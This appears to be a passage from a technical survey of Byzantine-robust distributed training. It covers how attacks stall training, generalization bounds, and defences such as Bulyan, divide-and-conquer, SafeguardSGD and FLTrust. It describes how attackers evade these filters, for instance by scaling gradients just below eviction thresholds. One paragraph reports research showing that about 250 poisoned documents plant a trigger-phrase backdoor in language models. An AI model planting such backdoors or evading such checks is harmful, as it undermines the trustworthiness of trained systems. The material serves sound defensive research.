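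A flat region is hard to distinguish from training that stopped too early. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen et al., 2025) describes long channels along which the loss falls extremely slowly. In a channel, at least two units acquire nearly equal input weights while their output weights grow towards plus and minus infinity. The units almost cancel, but their small difference, multiplied by the large output weights, acts as a new kind of unit. Small networks trained on regression tasks from standard random starts often ended up in these channels, which look like flat local minima unless inspected closely. A loss that barely changes over a few hundred rounds therefore doesn't prove that training has reached a minimum. But the channels had about the same training losses as ordinary minima, so ending up in one is not known to be harmful.

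### What the attacked runs show

The logistic regression of Fang and colleagues has a convex loss, so its high error probably means that its gradient never became small. Poor generalization is an unlikely explanation because the model has only 7,850 parameters and was trained on 60,000 images. The training error of their neural networks fell until it converged, which suggests that training did not stop too early, but the other three explanations remain possible.

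A local minimum clearly did not cause the high error in one set of runs. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) describes an attack on an earlier algorithm that limits each worker's total deviation over training. The attacker behaves honestly for most of the run, then uses its entire allowance within about five passes over the data. During the attack, four of ten workers multiply their gradients by −5. If the server averages all ten vectors, the result is −1.4 times the true gradient, so every step goes uphill. When the attack started within the first 75 passes, the network's weights diverged within one pass. When it started somewhat later, the objective exploded, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, and training diverged completely within three passes.

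*BadSampler* (2024) plots the loss around an attacked federated model. The surface was more uneven than without an attack, which the researchers interpret as a sign of damaged generalization. But an uneven surface does not show whether the training loss was low, and unless it was, there is no reason to prefer this explanation to a bad minimum.

El Mhamdi and colleagues' MNIST run, in which the attack stopped after 50 rounds, is the closest test of further honest training. The network did not recover in the next 950 rounds, which should have been long enough to train a new one. Krum uses one worker's batch of 83 images per round, so it used about 79,000 images in that time. Fang and colleagues' neural network, trained with Krum and no attack, reached a test error of 11 per cent after only 64,000 images, though on differently distributed data. El Mhamdi and colleagues used a weight penalty,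 but with their settings it would have shrunk a weight by less than a fifth in 950 rounds. With Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 settings, the penalty alone would shrink a weight by a factor of more than 20 over a full run.

The failure to recover is consistent with a bad local minimum, but also with inactive units. *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2024) explains that in a network with one hidden layer, a ReLU that is inactive on every possible input can never become active again, because the gradient for its incoming weights is always zero. The paper uses this to prove that training such networks will, with high probability, fail to reach the global minimum. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) deals with deep networks. Neither result implies a high loss, since a few inactive units do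 little harm when many others remain active. An attack could switch off many more, even if it changes only one coordinate as this one did, because a very large weight in the output layer causes large errors and therefore large gradients in the hidden layer. Saturated units, whose output hardly varies with the input, can block learning in a similar way.

The attack may also have moved the model too far for it to return in time. Suppose the attacked coordinate was the output layer's constant term for one digit, and honest gradients typically differed by 0.02 in each coordinate. Krum would have accepted an error of about 20 per round, enough to move the term by about 1,000 in 50 rounds at a step size of 1. The network would then assign every image to that digit. The honest gradient for the term would be about 0.9, so undoing the damage would take more than 1,100 rounds. If the honest gradients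 differed by only 0.005, about 300 rounds would be enough. The same could happen to logistic regression, which is convex, so a failure to recover does not by itself prove that non-convexity is the cause.

El Mhamdi and colleagues plot only the test accuracy of this run. None of these attack studies appears to report both the true gradient norm and the training loss of an attacked neural network at the end of training. Such measurements may exist elsewhere, but these studies do not establish why the neural networks that did not diverge had high error.

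In the MNIST run, a large true gradient would suggest that the model was still recovering. If the gradient was near zero and the training loss high, the next step would be to count the hidden units that are inactive on every training image, give them new random weights and resume honest training. If the model then recovered, that would suggest the inactive units were the cause. If nearly all units were already active, a bad minimum would be the more likely explanation.

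## Generalization bounds for training under attack

A model can fit the honest workers' data perfectly and still do badly on new examples, as the networks of Liu and colleagues did. A guarantee for new data must therefore also relate the training loss to the population loss.

Let $\hat F$ be the average loss on the honest workers' data, and let $F$ be the population loss, averaged over the distributions from which those workers draw. The *generalization error* of a model $w$ is $F(w) - \hat F(w)$. The minimum of the training loss is on average no higher than $F^*$, so the expected excess loss satisfies

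$$\mathbb{E}[F(w) - F^*] \le \mathbb{E}[F(w) - \hat F(w)] + \mathbb{E}[\hat F(w) - \min \hat F].$$

Gaucher and colleagues' bounds for strongly convex losses limit only the last term, the *optimization error*. The non-convex convergence theorems limit neither term.

### Why stable training generalizes

Let $w(S)$ be the model that training produces from the honest data $S$, whatever the Byzantine workers do along the way. Training is *$\epsilon$-uniformly stable* if

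$$\sup_z\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w(S); z) - \ell(w(S'); z)\big] \le \epsilon$$

for all datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example. In other words, replacing one example hardly changes the loss on any example.

To see why this limits the generalization error, suppose the honest workers hold $N$ examples. For each example $z_i$, draw a fresh one, $z_i'$, from the same distribution, and let $S_i$ be the data with $z_i'$ in place of $z_i$. Exchanging the names of $z_i$ and $z_i'$ changes no probabilities, so the expected loss of $w(S)$ on $z_i$ equals that of $w(S_i)$ on $z_i'$. Hence

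$$\mathbb{E}\big[F(w(S)) - \hat F(w(S))\big] = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w(S); z_i') - \ell(w(S_i); z_i')\big] \le \epsilon .$$

Each term compares two models at the same point, and their training data differ in one example, so no term exceeds $\epsilon$.

Stability does not limit the training loss. If the server's aggregation rule always outputs zero, the model never changes, so training is perfectly stable and the expected generalization error is zero, but the training loss stays at its initial value.

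### Byzantine workers and poisoned data

A worker with *poisoned data* follows the training procedure but uses false examples, which the attacker must choose before training starts. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) compares how these workers and Byzantine workers affect generalization.

Suppose the loss is convex and smooth, no example's gradient is longer than $C$, and the step size $\eta$ is at most $1/L$. Consider two training runs whose data differ in one example. If the server averaged only the honest gradients, a step could increase the distance between the two models by at most $2\eta C/((m-f)n)$, which is the effect of the replaced example. An $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule can deviate from the honest average by up to $\sqrt\kappa\,C$ in each run. (Here $\kappa$ refers to the spread of the honest vectors in the direction where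 they vary most, not their total spread.) Since the loss changes by at most $C$ times the distance, training for $T$ rounds is uniformly stable with

$$\epsilon = 2\eta C^2 T\left(\sqrt\kappa + \frac{1}{(m-f)n}\right).$$

For strongly convex losses, each step also shrinks earlier differences, and $2C^2/\lambda$ replaces $2\eta C^2T$.

With 100 workers, 600 examples each and 20 Byzantine workers, $\sqrt\kappa$ is at least 0.58, about 28,000 times the other term. More data per worker would not reduce $\sqrt\kappa$, because the theorem holds however much the honest workers' data differ. If the honest workers' full gradients differ from their average by at most $G$ in root mean square, $G$ can replace $C$ in the Byzantine term. When the honest workers' data come from the same distribution, $G$ typically shrinks as $n$ grows, which is consistent with the rates of Yin and colleagues.

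The strongly convex bound is informative only when a small fraction of the workers are Byzantine. If gradient norms are at most $C$ and the loss is $\lambda$-strongly convex, any two models are at most $2C/\lambda$ apart, so every algorithm is uniformly stable with $\epsilon = 2C^2/\lambda$. When at least a third of the workers are Byzantine, $\kappa$ is at least 1, and the bound is no smaller than this value.

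For poisoned data, Boudou and colleagues analyse *smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging* (SMEA), which averages the subset of $m-f$ vectors with the least spread in its most variable direction. Replacing one example can change at most $f$ of the selected workers, and poisoned workers still send gradients of length at most $C$, so $f/(m-f)$ replaces $\sqrt\kappa$ in the convex bound. The table compares the two terms for 100 workers, using the smallest possible $\kappa$.

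| Misbehaving workers | Poisoned data, $f/(m-f)$ | Byzantine workers, $\sqrt{f/(m-2f)}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| 49 | 0.96 | 4.9 |

For SMEA, Boudou and colleagues prove lower bounds on $\epsilon$ that match the upper bounds up to constants. They do this for poisoned data, and for Byzantine workers when these make up at least a third of all workers but stay clearly below half. With fewer Byzantine workers, their lower bound is of the same order as for poisoned data, so the difference in the first two rows might be due to the proof.

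SMEA is hard to run with 100 workers when 20 are Byzantine, because it would have to compare about $5\times10^{20}$ subsets. A faster variant exists.

### Why Byzantine workers do more harm

A case with three workers shows the difference. The model has one parameter $w$, and the loss is $wz$ for examples $z$ between −1 and 1, so the gradient is $z$. One honest worker's examples are all 1, and the other's are all −1. The Byzantine worker sends 2. SMEA averages the two closest values, 1 and 2, and the model moves by $-1.5\,\eta$ per round.

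If one of the first worker's $n$ examples is now replaced by 0, that worker's gradient falls to $1-1/n$, and the Byzantine worker responds by sending an enormous number. SMEA discards that number and averages the two honest gradients, which gives $-1/(2n)$. The model now moves slightly in the opposite direction. After $T$ rounds, replacing one example has changed the model by more than $1.5\,\eta T$.

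A worker with poisoned data cannot send a gradient of 2, because no example has that gradient, and it cannot change its strategy after seeing another worker's message.

Poisoned data can still change which workers SMEA averages. If the three gradients are 0, −1 and very slightly less than 1, SMEA averages the first and third. Changing one of the first worker's examples from 0 to −1 lowers its gradient to $-1/n$, and SMEA then averages the first and second. A plain average would hardly move, so robust aggregation makes training less stable here. Whether some robust rule avoids this is an open question.

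These examples concern stability, and the actual generalization error could be much smaller. Boudou and colleagues construct data, with one example per worker, for which the generalization error is exactly $\epsilon/(4(m-f))$. On these data, a Byzantine attack causes a larger error than any data poisoning, by a factor of order $(m-f)/\sqrt{f(m-2f)}$. This expression equals 2 when a third of the workers are Byzantine and exceeds $\sqrt m/2$ when just under half are. But with 80 honest workers, the generalization error is only $\epsilon/320$. The construction proves that Byzantine workers can do more harm than poisoned data, but it does not show that the harm can be as large as the stability bound allows.

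A numerical check of this used five rounds and 15 workers, of which one to seven misbehaved. Under the worst data poisoning, the measured generalization error closely matched the upper bound divided by $4(m-f)$, which is 0.15 for five poisoned workers and 0.31 for seven. The Byzantine attack caused a significantly larger error for every number of misbehaving workers, even when they made up less than a third of the total. The experiment used the same artificial linear loss as the proof, so it confirms the calculation but doesn't estimate the error on realistic data.

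Boudou and colleagues also cite experiments on real data, including those of Fang and colleagues, in which Byzantine attacks reduced test accuracy more than poisoned data did. Test accuracy alone cannot confirm their explanation, because it also falls when an attack raises the training loss.

### The price of dropping convexity

Without convexity, a gradient step can increase the distance between two models by a factor of up to $1+\eta L$. At a constant step size of $1/L$, a tiny difference could double in every round. Boudou and colleagues still obtain a non-convex bound, but they need three further conditions:

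- The step size in round $t$ is at most $c/(Lt)$ for some constant $c$, which limits the growth of a difference between rounds $t_0$ and $T$ to $(T/t_0)^c$.
- Each worker uses one random example per round, so the two runs stay identical until a worker draws the replaced example.
- The loss never exceeds some value $\ell_{\max}$.

The resulting stability bound is

$$2\left(\frac{2C^2}{L}\Big(\sqrt\kappa + \frac{1}{(m-f)n}\Big)\right)^{\frac{1}{c+1}}\left(\frac{\ell_{\max}T}{n}\right)^{\frac{c}{c+1}} .$$

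For poisoned data with SMEA, $f/(m-f)$ again replaces $\sqrt\kappa$.

These conditions are restrictive. With $c = 1$, the first 1,000 step sizes add up to about $7.5/L$, the same as seven or eight steps of constant size $1/L$. The bound also grows with the number of rounds, and it is trivially true once it exceeds $\ell_{\max}$. For $C^2 = L\,\ell_{\max}$, $c = 1$ and the same 100 workers, this happens after about 130 rounds, when no worker has used more than 130 of its 600 examples.

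The second condition also limits what the attacker may know. If Byzantine workers could read the honest workers' data, as Chen, Su and Xu assume, they could treat the two datasets differently starting in the first round. Even where the bound is informative, it limits only the generalization error, not the training loss.

### Training without a server

*Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (Ye, Sun and Ling, 2025) studies workers that exchange models directly with their neighbours and combine the models they receive with a robust rule. It assumes bounds on the gradient noise $\sigma$ and the heterogeneity $G$, but not on the gradients themselves. It also replaces uniform stability with an average version, the mean squared distance $s$ between models trained on datasets that differ in one example.

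For strongly convex losses, $h$ honest workers and a starting distance $r_0$ from the best model on the training data, the generalization error is at most of order

$$\frac{r_0^2 + \sigma^2 + G^2}{\lambda hn} + (4\rho^2h + \chi^2)(\sigma^2+G^2),$$

up to a logarithm in the $\sigma^2$ term. The constant $\rho$ measures how far a robust rule's output can be from a weighted average of honest models, and $\chi$ measures how unequally those averages weight the honest workers. The second part does not shrink with more data.

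A worker that trains alone avoids this remainder, but its bound has $n$ in place of $hn$ and adds a term for the difference between its distribution and the overall one. Ye and colleagues conclude that cooperation is unnecessary if all workers share one distribution, and worthwhile if their data are scarce and very different. Their conclusion comes from comparing two upper bounds, so it does not prove which option has the lower error.

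In experiments on MNIST, ten workers, two of them Byzantine, trained a strongly convex classifier under four attacks. The gap between test and training loss was larger with an attack than without one, and it grew as the workers' data became more heterogeneous. When the data were very heterogeneous, a worker that trained alone had a much larger gap than the cooperating workers.

The theorem also assumes that the best model has zero population loss. If losses are never negative, this model must fit practically every example perfectly, which is a strong assumption when workers' data differ. The experiments do not satisfy this assumption because their loss includes a penalty on the weights.

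Ye and colleagues leave general non-convex losses as an open question. Their proof uses the inequality

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[F(w)-\hat F(w)]\big| \le \frac{v+L}{2}\,s + \frac Lv\,\mathbb{E}[\hat F(w)],$$

which holds for every $v > 0$. The last term contains the training loss, which convergence guarantees for non-convex objectives do not bound. Earlier analyses covered non-convex losses by assuming bounded gradients, which removes this term. In this approach, the missing bound on the training loss therefore blocks the bound on the generalization error as well.

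### Privacy noise

Honest workers may add random noise to their gradients before sending them, to prevent others from inferring what data they hold. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) show in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* that this noise can worsen or improve generalization, depending on the amount.

If the noise has standard deviation $\tau$ in each coordinate, the sum in brackets in the convex stability bound gains a term

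$$\sqrt\kappa\,\frac{\tau}{C}\sqrt{1+\frac{d}{m-f}} .$$

Noise spreads out the honest vectors, so a Byzantine vector can deviate further before the rule rejects it. For the MNIST model with 7,850 parameters and 80 honest workers, the square root containing $d$ is about 10. Noise with $\tau = C/10$ therefore doubles the Byzantine part of the bound.

Very strong noise has the opposite effect. The attack in the lower-bound proof resembles the one with three workers. The Byzantine workers use the honest messages to find out whether a particular example is in the data, then choose their own messages accordingly. With enough noise, they can't tell, and the attack fails. More generally, strong privacy makes training stable if the loss is bounded, because the distribution of trained models hardly depends on any single example.

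The experiments used seven workers, one of them Byzantine, with 200 examples for each honest worker. For logistic regression on synthetic data and on MNIST, the average generalization error first rose with the noise and then fell, although individual runs varied widely. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly, but the theorems cover only convex losses. Boudou and colleagues note that practical privacy levels usually fall in the range where more noise makes generalization worse. When the noise is very high, a small generalization error does not mean the model is accurate, since a model that has learned almost nothing does about equally badly on training examples and new ones.

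### Population gradients and training gradients

The convergence guarantees differ in which gradient they bound. Theorem 3 of Yin and colleagues bounds the gradient of the population loss, as does the theorem of Dorfman and colleagues, where workers draw fresh examples in every round. Gaucher and colleagues bound the gradient of the honest workers' training loss.

Foster, Sekhari and Sridharan (2018), in *Uniform Convergence of Gradients for Non-Convex Learning and Optimization*, study when a small training gradient implies a small population gradient. They bound the largest difference between the two,

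$$\sup_w \lVert\nabla\hat F(w) - \nabla F(w)\rVert ,$$

for $N$ independent examples from one distribution. Their setting has no attacker, but because the bound covers all models at once, it also applies to a model towards which Byzantine workers have steered training.

For smooth losses on a bounded set of parameters, a grid argument like that of Yin and colleagues gives a difference of order $\sqrt{d/N}$. Foster and colleagues remove the dependence on $d$ for some models that apply a smooth nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the inputs, if the weights and inputs have bounded norms.

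In the worst case, a bound that does not depend on $d$ is impossible even for a single ReLU. Such a bound does hold for models that keep most examples away from the point where the ReLU switches on or off. In a worked example, it shrinks only like $N^{-1/12}$, where $N$ is the number of examples, so halving it takes 4,096 times as much data.

A small population gradient still does not imply a small population loss, as the two-minimum example showed. To bound the loss, Foster and colleagues add a *gradient domination* condition,

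$$F(w) - F^* \le K\,\lVert\nabla F(w)\rVert^a \quad\text{for some } a \text{ between 1 and 2.}$$

The PL inequality is the case $a = 2$. Only the population loss must satisfy the condition, so the training loss may have bad local minima, as long as its gradient there is close to the population gradient. Foster and colleagues prove the condition for certain non-convex regression problems, including one with a logistic output and squared loss. The constants can still be very poor, because the assumptions involve a minimum slope that may be as small as $e^{-BR}$, where $B$ and $R$ bound the norms of the weights and inputs. For $BR = 10$, this is about 1/22,000.

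### Errors on inputs the attacker chooses

All these bounds concern average performance, but an attacker may care about only a few inputs. If those inputs make up one in 10,000 examples, misclassifying all of them raises the test error by at most 0.01 percentage points. If they never occur naturally, for instance because they contain a secret marker, misclassifying them does not raise the test error at all.

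Uniform stability does not rule out targeted mistakes, even though its definition covers every possible input, because it compares two models trained on almost the same data, and both can make the same mistake. Training would be perfectly stable under an attack that always produced the same compromised model.

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, demonstrated such attacks on federated learning. They targeted inputs that look easy to classify but rarely appear in training or test data. For example, they made an image classifier label pictures of one airline's planes as trucks. They also proved that, in general, a model that resists all such attacks must resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes. Making models resist adversarial examples is a major unsolved problem.

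Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to make language models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The number was roughly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. The experiments used ordinary training, with no Byzantine workers or robust aggregation. For the largest models, the malicious documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the training text, far too little to show up in an average over that text.

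## Defences that aim at low error

Byzantine workers can ruin a neural network even when the length of the aggregation error is bounded. Some defences restrict the error further, and others check the model on data that the server trusts. Most did well in their original experiments, but few of the accompanying theorems cover accuracy.

### Bulyan

El Mhamdi and colleagues designed Bulyan to stop their own attack, which hides a large error in a single coordinate. Bulyan builds on an existing rule such as Krum and requires $m \ge 4f+3$. With Krum, it works as follows:

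1. The server applies Krum, moves the chosen vector to a separate set, and repeats this with the remaining vectors until the set contains $m-2f$ of them.
2. In each coordinate, the server finds the median of the selected values and averages the $m-4f$ values closest to it.

With 39 workers, nine of them Byzantine, the first step selects 21 vectors and the second averages only three values per coordinate.

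The second step stops the attack. In each coordinate, it leaves out the $2f$ values farthest from the median. At most $f$ of these are Byzantine, so at least $f$ are honest. A Byzantine value can therefore affect the average only if it is at least as close to the median as some honest value. El Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that the output differs from any honest worker's value by an expected amount of order $\sigma/\sqrt d$ in every coordinate, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of an honest vector.

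Their proof gets this bound by dividing a bound for the whole vector by $\sqrt d$, which is valid only if the noise is spread evenly over the coordinates. If most of the noise is in one coordinate, the error there can be of order $\sigma$. The bound therefore holds on average over the coordinates, but not necessarily for each one.

For the MNIST network with about 80,000 parameters, the original attack could hide an error in a single weight about 200 times as large as the usual disagreement between honest workers. When noise is spread evenly across coordinates, Bulyan reduces that error to about the size of the usual disagreement, $\sigma/\sqrt d$. But errors of this size in all $d$ coordinates add up to a vector of length $\sigma$, so the whole output can still be as far off as a typical honest vector. The small-deviation attack of *A Little Is Enough* uses errors of this kind.

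Bulyan's convergence theorem states that the models almost surely reach a region where the gradient is zero. It relies on Krum's theorem, which assumes a noise condition that real training almost never meets. The proof also treats the selections as independent, although each depends on which vectors the earlier ones removed. In the last two selections, Krum chooses from only $2f+2$ and $2f+1$ vectors, but it needs at least $2f+3$ if none of the Byzantine vectors have been removed.

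Repairing these gaps would not make the theorem bound the error, because nothing in the argument depends on the value of the loss. A tighter limit on each coordinate plausibly makes it harder for an attacker to push a model into a bad region, but El Mhamdi and colleagues support this only with experiments.

In tests with 30 honest and nine Byzantine workers, Bulyan was unaffected by the attack on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 and matched the accuracy of averaging only the honest gradients. Without an attack, it learned more slowly than averaging when batches were small. The difference became minimal at about 24 images per batch on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10.

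Other attacks did far more damage. When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested AlexNet on CIFAR-10, Bulyan's accuracy was 66.9 per cent without an attack. The small-deviation attack reduced it by 33.8 percentage points, a larger drop than for the trimmed mean, the median or Krum. An attack tailored to Bulyan reduced its accuracy by 45.6 points.

### Divide-and-conquer

The defence that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr propose, divide-and-conquer (DnC), resembles the filtering of Zhu and colleagues in looking for shifts that add up along one direction:

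1. The server picks a random subset of the coordinates, 10,000 in their experiments, because the next steps would be too expensive with all of them.
2. It subtracts the workers' average and finds the direction $v$ in which the remaining vectors vary most.
3. It scores each worker by the squared length of its vector's projection on $v$ and discards the workers with the highest scores. In the experiments with data from one distribution, it discards as many as there are Byzantine workers.
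4. It can repeat this with other random coordinates. Finally, it averages the full vectors of the workers that passed every time.

The accompanying lemma gives a condition under which projections separate honest from malicious vectors. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the vectors is malicious, and that neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. If the two groups' means satisfy

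$$\lVert \mu_{\text{honest}} - \mu_{\text{malicious}}\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

then some threshold exists such that fewer than a share $\varepsilon$ of the honest vectors score above it and fewer than a share $\varepsilon$ of the malicious ones score below it.

For $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the means have to be about $5.5\,\sigma$ apart, which is a small distance in 10,000 dimensions. If honest workers' values have independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, a shift of $0.3\,\sigma$ in every coordinate has length $0.3\,\sigma\sqrt{10{,}000} = 30\,\sigma$, more than five times the required distance.

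The lemma does not guarantee that the server removes every malicious vector. With 40 honest and 10 malicious workers, it allows seven honest vectors to score above the threshold. The server could then discard those seven and only three malicious ones. The lemma also concerns whole distributions, whereas the server estimates the direction from only 50 vectors, so its estimate is noisy.

If the means are less than $5.5\,\sigma$ apart, all ten malicious vectors may pass. They then make up a quarter of the 40 vectors in the average and shift it by up to about $1.4\,\sigma$. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr observed that attacks below the threshold did not noticeably reduce accuracy, but their proof covers only the removal of vectors and does not bound the final model's loss.

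The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, that each attack caused in the same AlexNet test when the attacker knew every honest gradient. The middle column gives the drop for whichever earlier defence remained most accurate under that attack.

| Attack | Best earlier defence | DnC |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| Small deviations | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| Tailored to an earlier rule | 36.8 | 4.3 |
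| Limited largest distance | 27.8 | 3.5 |
| Limited sum of squared distances | 16.9 | 2.0 |
| Adapted to DnC | – | 6.1 |

The largest drop in accuracy shrank from 36.8 points to 6.1, so accuracy under the worst attack rose from 30.8 to 61.5 per cent. On the deeper network VGG11, the largest drop shrank from 32.5 points to 6.3.

The 6.1 figure is only as reliable as the attack used to obtain it. The attacker again fixes the direction of the shift in advance, then chooses the length that lets the largest number of malicious vectors survive the filter. This is a sensible aim, but a different direction might do more harm, and so might a larger shift with only a few surviving vectors.

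DnC was much weaker with heterogeneous data. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided among workers by writer, its accuracy was 86.6 per cent without an attack. An attacker who knew the honest gradients reduced it to 7.3 per cent, while attackers who did not know them reduced it by at most 12.7 points. The honest gradients on this dataset do not point in one common direction, so the direction of greatest variance may reflect differences between writers instead of the attack.

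Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also tried resampling, which is meant to make the vectors more alike before the server filters them, but it made DnC worse. With resampling, even attackers without access to the honest gradients could reduce accuracy by 79.1 points.

### SafeguardSGD

Krum, Bulyan and DnC judge every round separately, so a worker can deviate slightly in the same direction each time without looking suspicious. SafeguardSGD, which *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* introduced and which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2021, keeps a record for each worker:

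1. The server adds up each worker's gradients over two windows, a short one of $T_0$ rounds and a long one of $T_1$ rounds. Both sums restart when their windows end.
2. For each window, it looks for a worker whose sum lies within a threshold of the sums of more than half of all workers, and uses that sum as a reference.
3. It permanently removes every worker whose sum is more than twice the threshold away from the reference in either window.
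4. It averages the current gradients of the workers it trusted at the start of the round, adds a little random noise, and takes a step.

Honest noise partly cancels over time, so an honest worker's sum drifts by order $\sqrt t$ after $t$ rounds, whereas the sum of a worker that always errs in the same direction drifts by order $t$. To avoid removal, such a worker must keep its total error over $t$ rounds to order $\sqrt t$, so its average error per round is of order $1/\sqrt t$.

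The theorem gives a second-order guarantee. It assumes that the gradient and the Hessian change smoothly, that honest workers' gradients equal the true gradient on average, and that their noise never exceeds a fixed bound. Up to constants and logarithms, after

$$T = \Big(\alpha^2 + \frac1m\Big)\frac{d\,(F(w_0)-F^*)}{\varepsilon^4}$$

rounds, at least a constant fraction of the models satisfy $\lVert\nabla F(w)\rVert \le \varepsilon$ and have no Hessian eigenvalue below $-\sqrt\varepsilon$. In other words, they are approximate local minima, which may still be bad ones.

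The experiments trained ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 parameters, on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of them Byzantine. With an initial excess loss of 2.3, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and all constants set to 1, the formula gives about 1.6 billion rounds. The experiments ran for 140 passes over 50,000 images, which is at most 700,000 rounds if each of the ten workers used at least one image per round.

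The thresholds in the proof are also too loose to explain the results. With ten workers and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the window would have to span nearly 60,000 rounds before the proof's threshold could detect a worker that always deviates by 0.3 times the largest possible honest noise. The experiments instead used thresholds chosen with the help of a preliminary run on an honest worker, so the server needs some trusted data after all.

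SafeguardSGD did very well with these thresholds. The table shows test accuracy in per cent. Training with only the honest workers reached 91.7 per cent. Krum faced three Byzantine workers because it cannot tolerate four among ten. Zeno, another method in the comparison, uses a few examples to estimate whether each gradient would reduce the loss.

| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Geometric median | Krum | Zeno |
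|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small deviations | 91.8 | 22.0 | 22.4 | 33.4 |
| Reversed gradients | 92.1 | 59.7 | 70.9 | 22.4 |
| Flipped labels | 92.4 | 83.1 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Gradients from 1,000 rounds earlier | 91.4 | 74.4 | 79.3 | 77.3 |
| Reversed gradients, times 0.6 | 89.3 | 23.1 | 28.7 | 74.5 |

The last attack targets SafeguardSGD. The four Byzantine workers send gradients multiplied by −0.6, a factor just small enough for all of them to escape removal. The server then averages these with six honest gradients, which gives (6 − 2.4)/10 = 0.36 times the true gradient, so the step is shorter but still points downhill. Since the server removed nobody, plain averaging would have done about as well, so this result shows how mild an attack has to be to go undetected. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 60 per cent under this attack, compared with 68 per cent under small deviations.

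Step 4 has a more serious weakness. The server removes a misbehaving worker only after using its current gradient, so every Byzantine worker can contribute at least one vector of any size. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) demonstrates this with ten workers, four of them Byzantine. In a single round, either the first or the 2,000th, the Byzantine workers send random vectors with a standard deviation of $10^8$. SafeguardSGD expels them, but the model does not recover. Centred clipping withstands this attack easily because it limits how much each vector can affect the update.

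The proof of SafeguardSGD avoids the problem by assuming that Byzantine vectors stay within a fixed distance of the true gradient. A footnote justifies this assumption on the grounds that the server could filter out more distant vectors. Such a filter would be easy to add, but the published algorithm does not include it.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* also objects that the thresholds varied with the attack. For example, they were 1 and 2 for one attack and 2 and 7 for flipped labels. An attacker can wait until the server has set its thresholds and then choose a different attack.

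*Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator* (2026) later tested SafeguardSGD on another task, and the results support keeping a history. SafeguardSGD evicted overt attackers within one to three rounds. It took until between rounds 10 and 28 to evict a stealthier attacker, depending on the attack's settings, and the attacker could influence the model until then. Krum, which never evicts anyone, selected the malicious update in many rounds.

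Heterogeneous data would undermine this approach. If an honest worker's data differ from the others', its gradients deviate consistently, so its sum drifts in proportion to $t$, just like an attacker's. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that all honest workers have the same expected gradient. The server also has to recognize workers from one round to the next. It can readmit every worker when the long window ends, so that workers that failed earlier can rejoin. The guarantee still holds, but expelled attackers return too.

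### Checking workers against trusted data

If the server has even a small set of reliable examples, it can measure how each worker's update affects the model. Fang and colleagues proposed two such defences. For each worker, the server applies its usual aggregation rule with and without that worker's update, then compares the two resulting models on these examples. *Error-rate-based rejection* (ERR) discards the $f$ workers whose inclusion raises the error rate most. *Loss-function-based rejection* (LFR) does the same with the loss. The server then aggregates the remaining updates.

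They tested both on logistic regression for MNIST with 100 validation images. Twenty of the 100 workers were Byzantine and had access only to their own data. The table gives the test error under attack. The first row uses an attack designed for Krum, and the other two use one designed for the trimmed mean.

| Rule | No attack | Attack, no check | With ERR | With LFR | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
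| Krum | 14% | 72% | 62% | 58% | 48% |
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 21% | 12% | 12% |
| Median | 13% | 19% | 25% | 13% | 14% |

LFR completely undid the damage for the trimmed mean and the median, but not for Krum. ERR helped less and even made the median perform worse. With 100 images, the error rate can only change in steps of one percentage point, and leaving out one worker in 100 often changes no classifications. The loss also changes when the predicted probabilities shift slightly, so it can still be used to rank the workers.

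Neither defence comes with a proof, and both can discard honest workers, especially those with new or unusual data. Under the attack designed for Krum, adding LFR to the trimmed mean raised the test error from 15 to 18 per cent.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr later attacked the combination of ERR, LFR and the trimmed mean. AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 66.8 to 10.5 per cent, about the level of guessing. On MNIST, accuracy fell by 84.2 percentage points, compared with only 11.0 for the trimmed mean alone under the attack designed for it. The combined defence is probably weak partly because it tests workers one at a time, and leaving out one of many colluding workers may hardly change the aggregate.

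Some of the same researchers as Fang's group later proposed FLTrust, which uses trusted data to judge directions instead:

1. The server computes its own update $g_0$ on a small trusted dataset.
2. It gives worker $i$ a weight equal to the cosine of the angle between $g_i$ and $g_0$, or zero if the cosine is negative.
3. It rescales every worker's update to the length of $g_0$ and takes the weighted average.

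A long vector therefore has no more influence than a short one in the same direction, and the result cannot point against the server's own update. This holds even if most workers are Byzantine.

An attacker who knows $g_0$ can still gain disproportionate influence. Suppose the noisy updates of 80 honest workers each have a cosine of 0.1 with $g_0$, so their weights add up to 8. If 20 Byzantine workers send vectors at 45 degrees to $g_0$, each vector has a cosine of 0.71, and their weights add up to 14. The Byzantine workers then hold nearly two thirds of the total weight and can push the average sideways relative to $g_0$, though not backwards.

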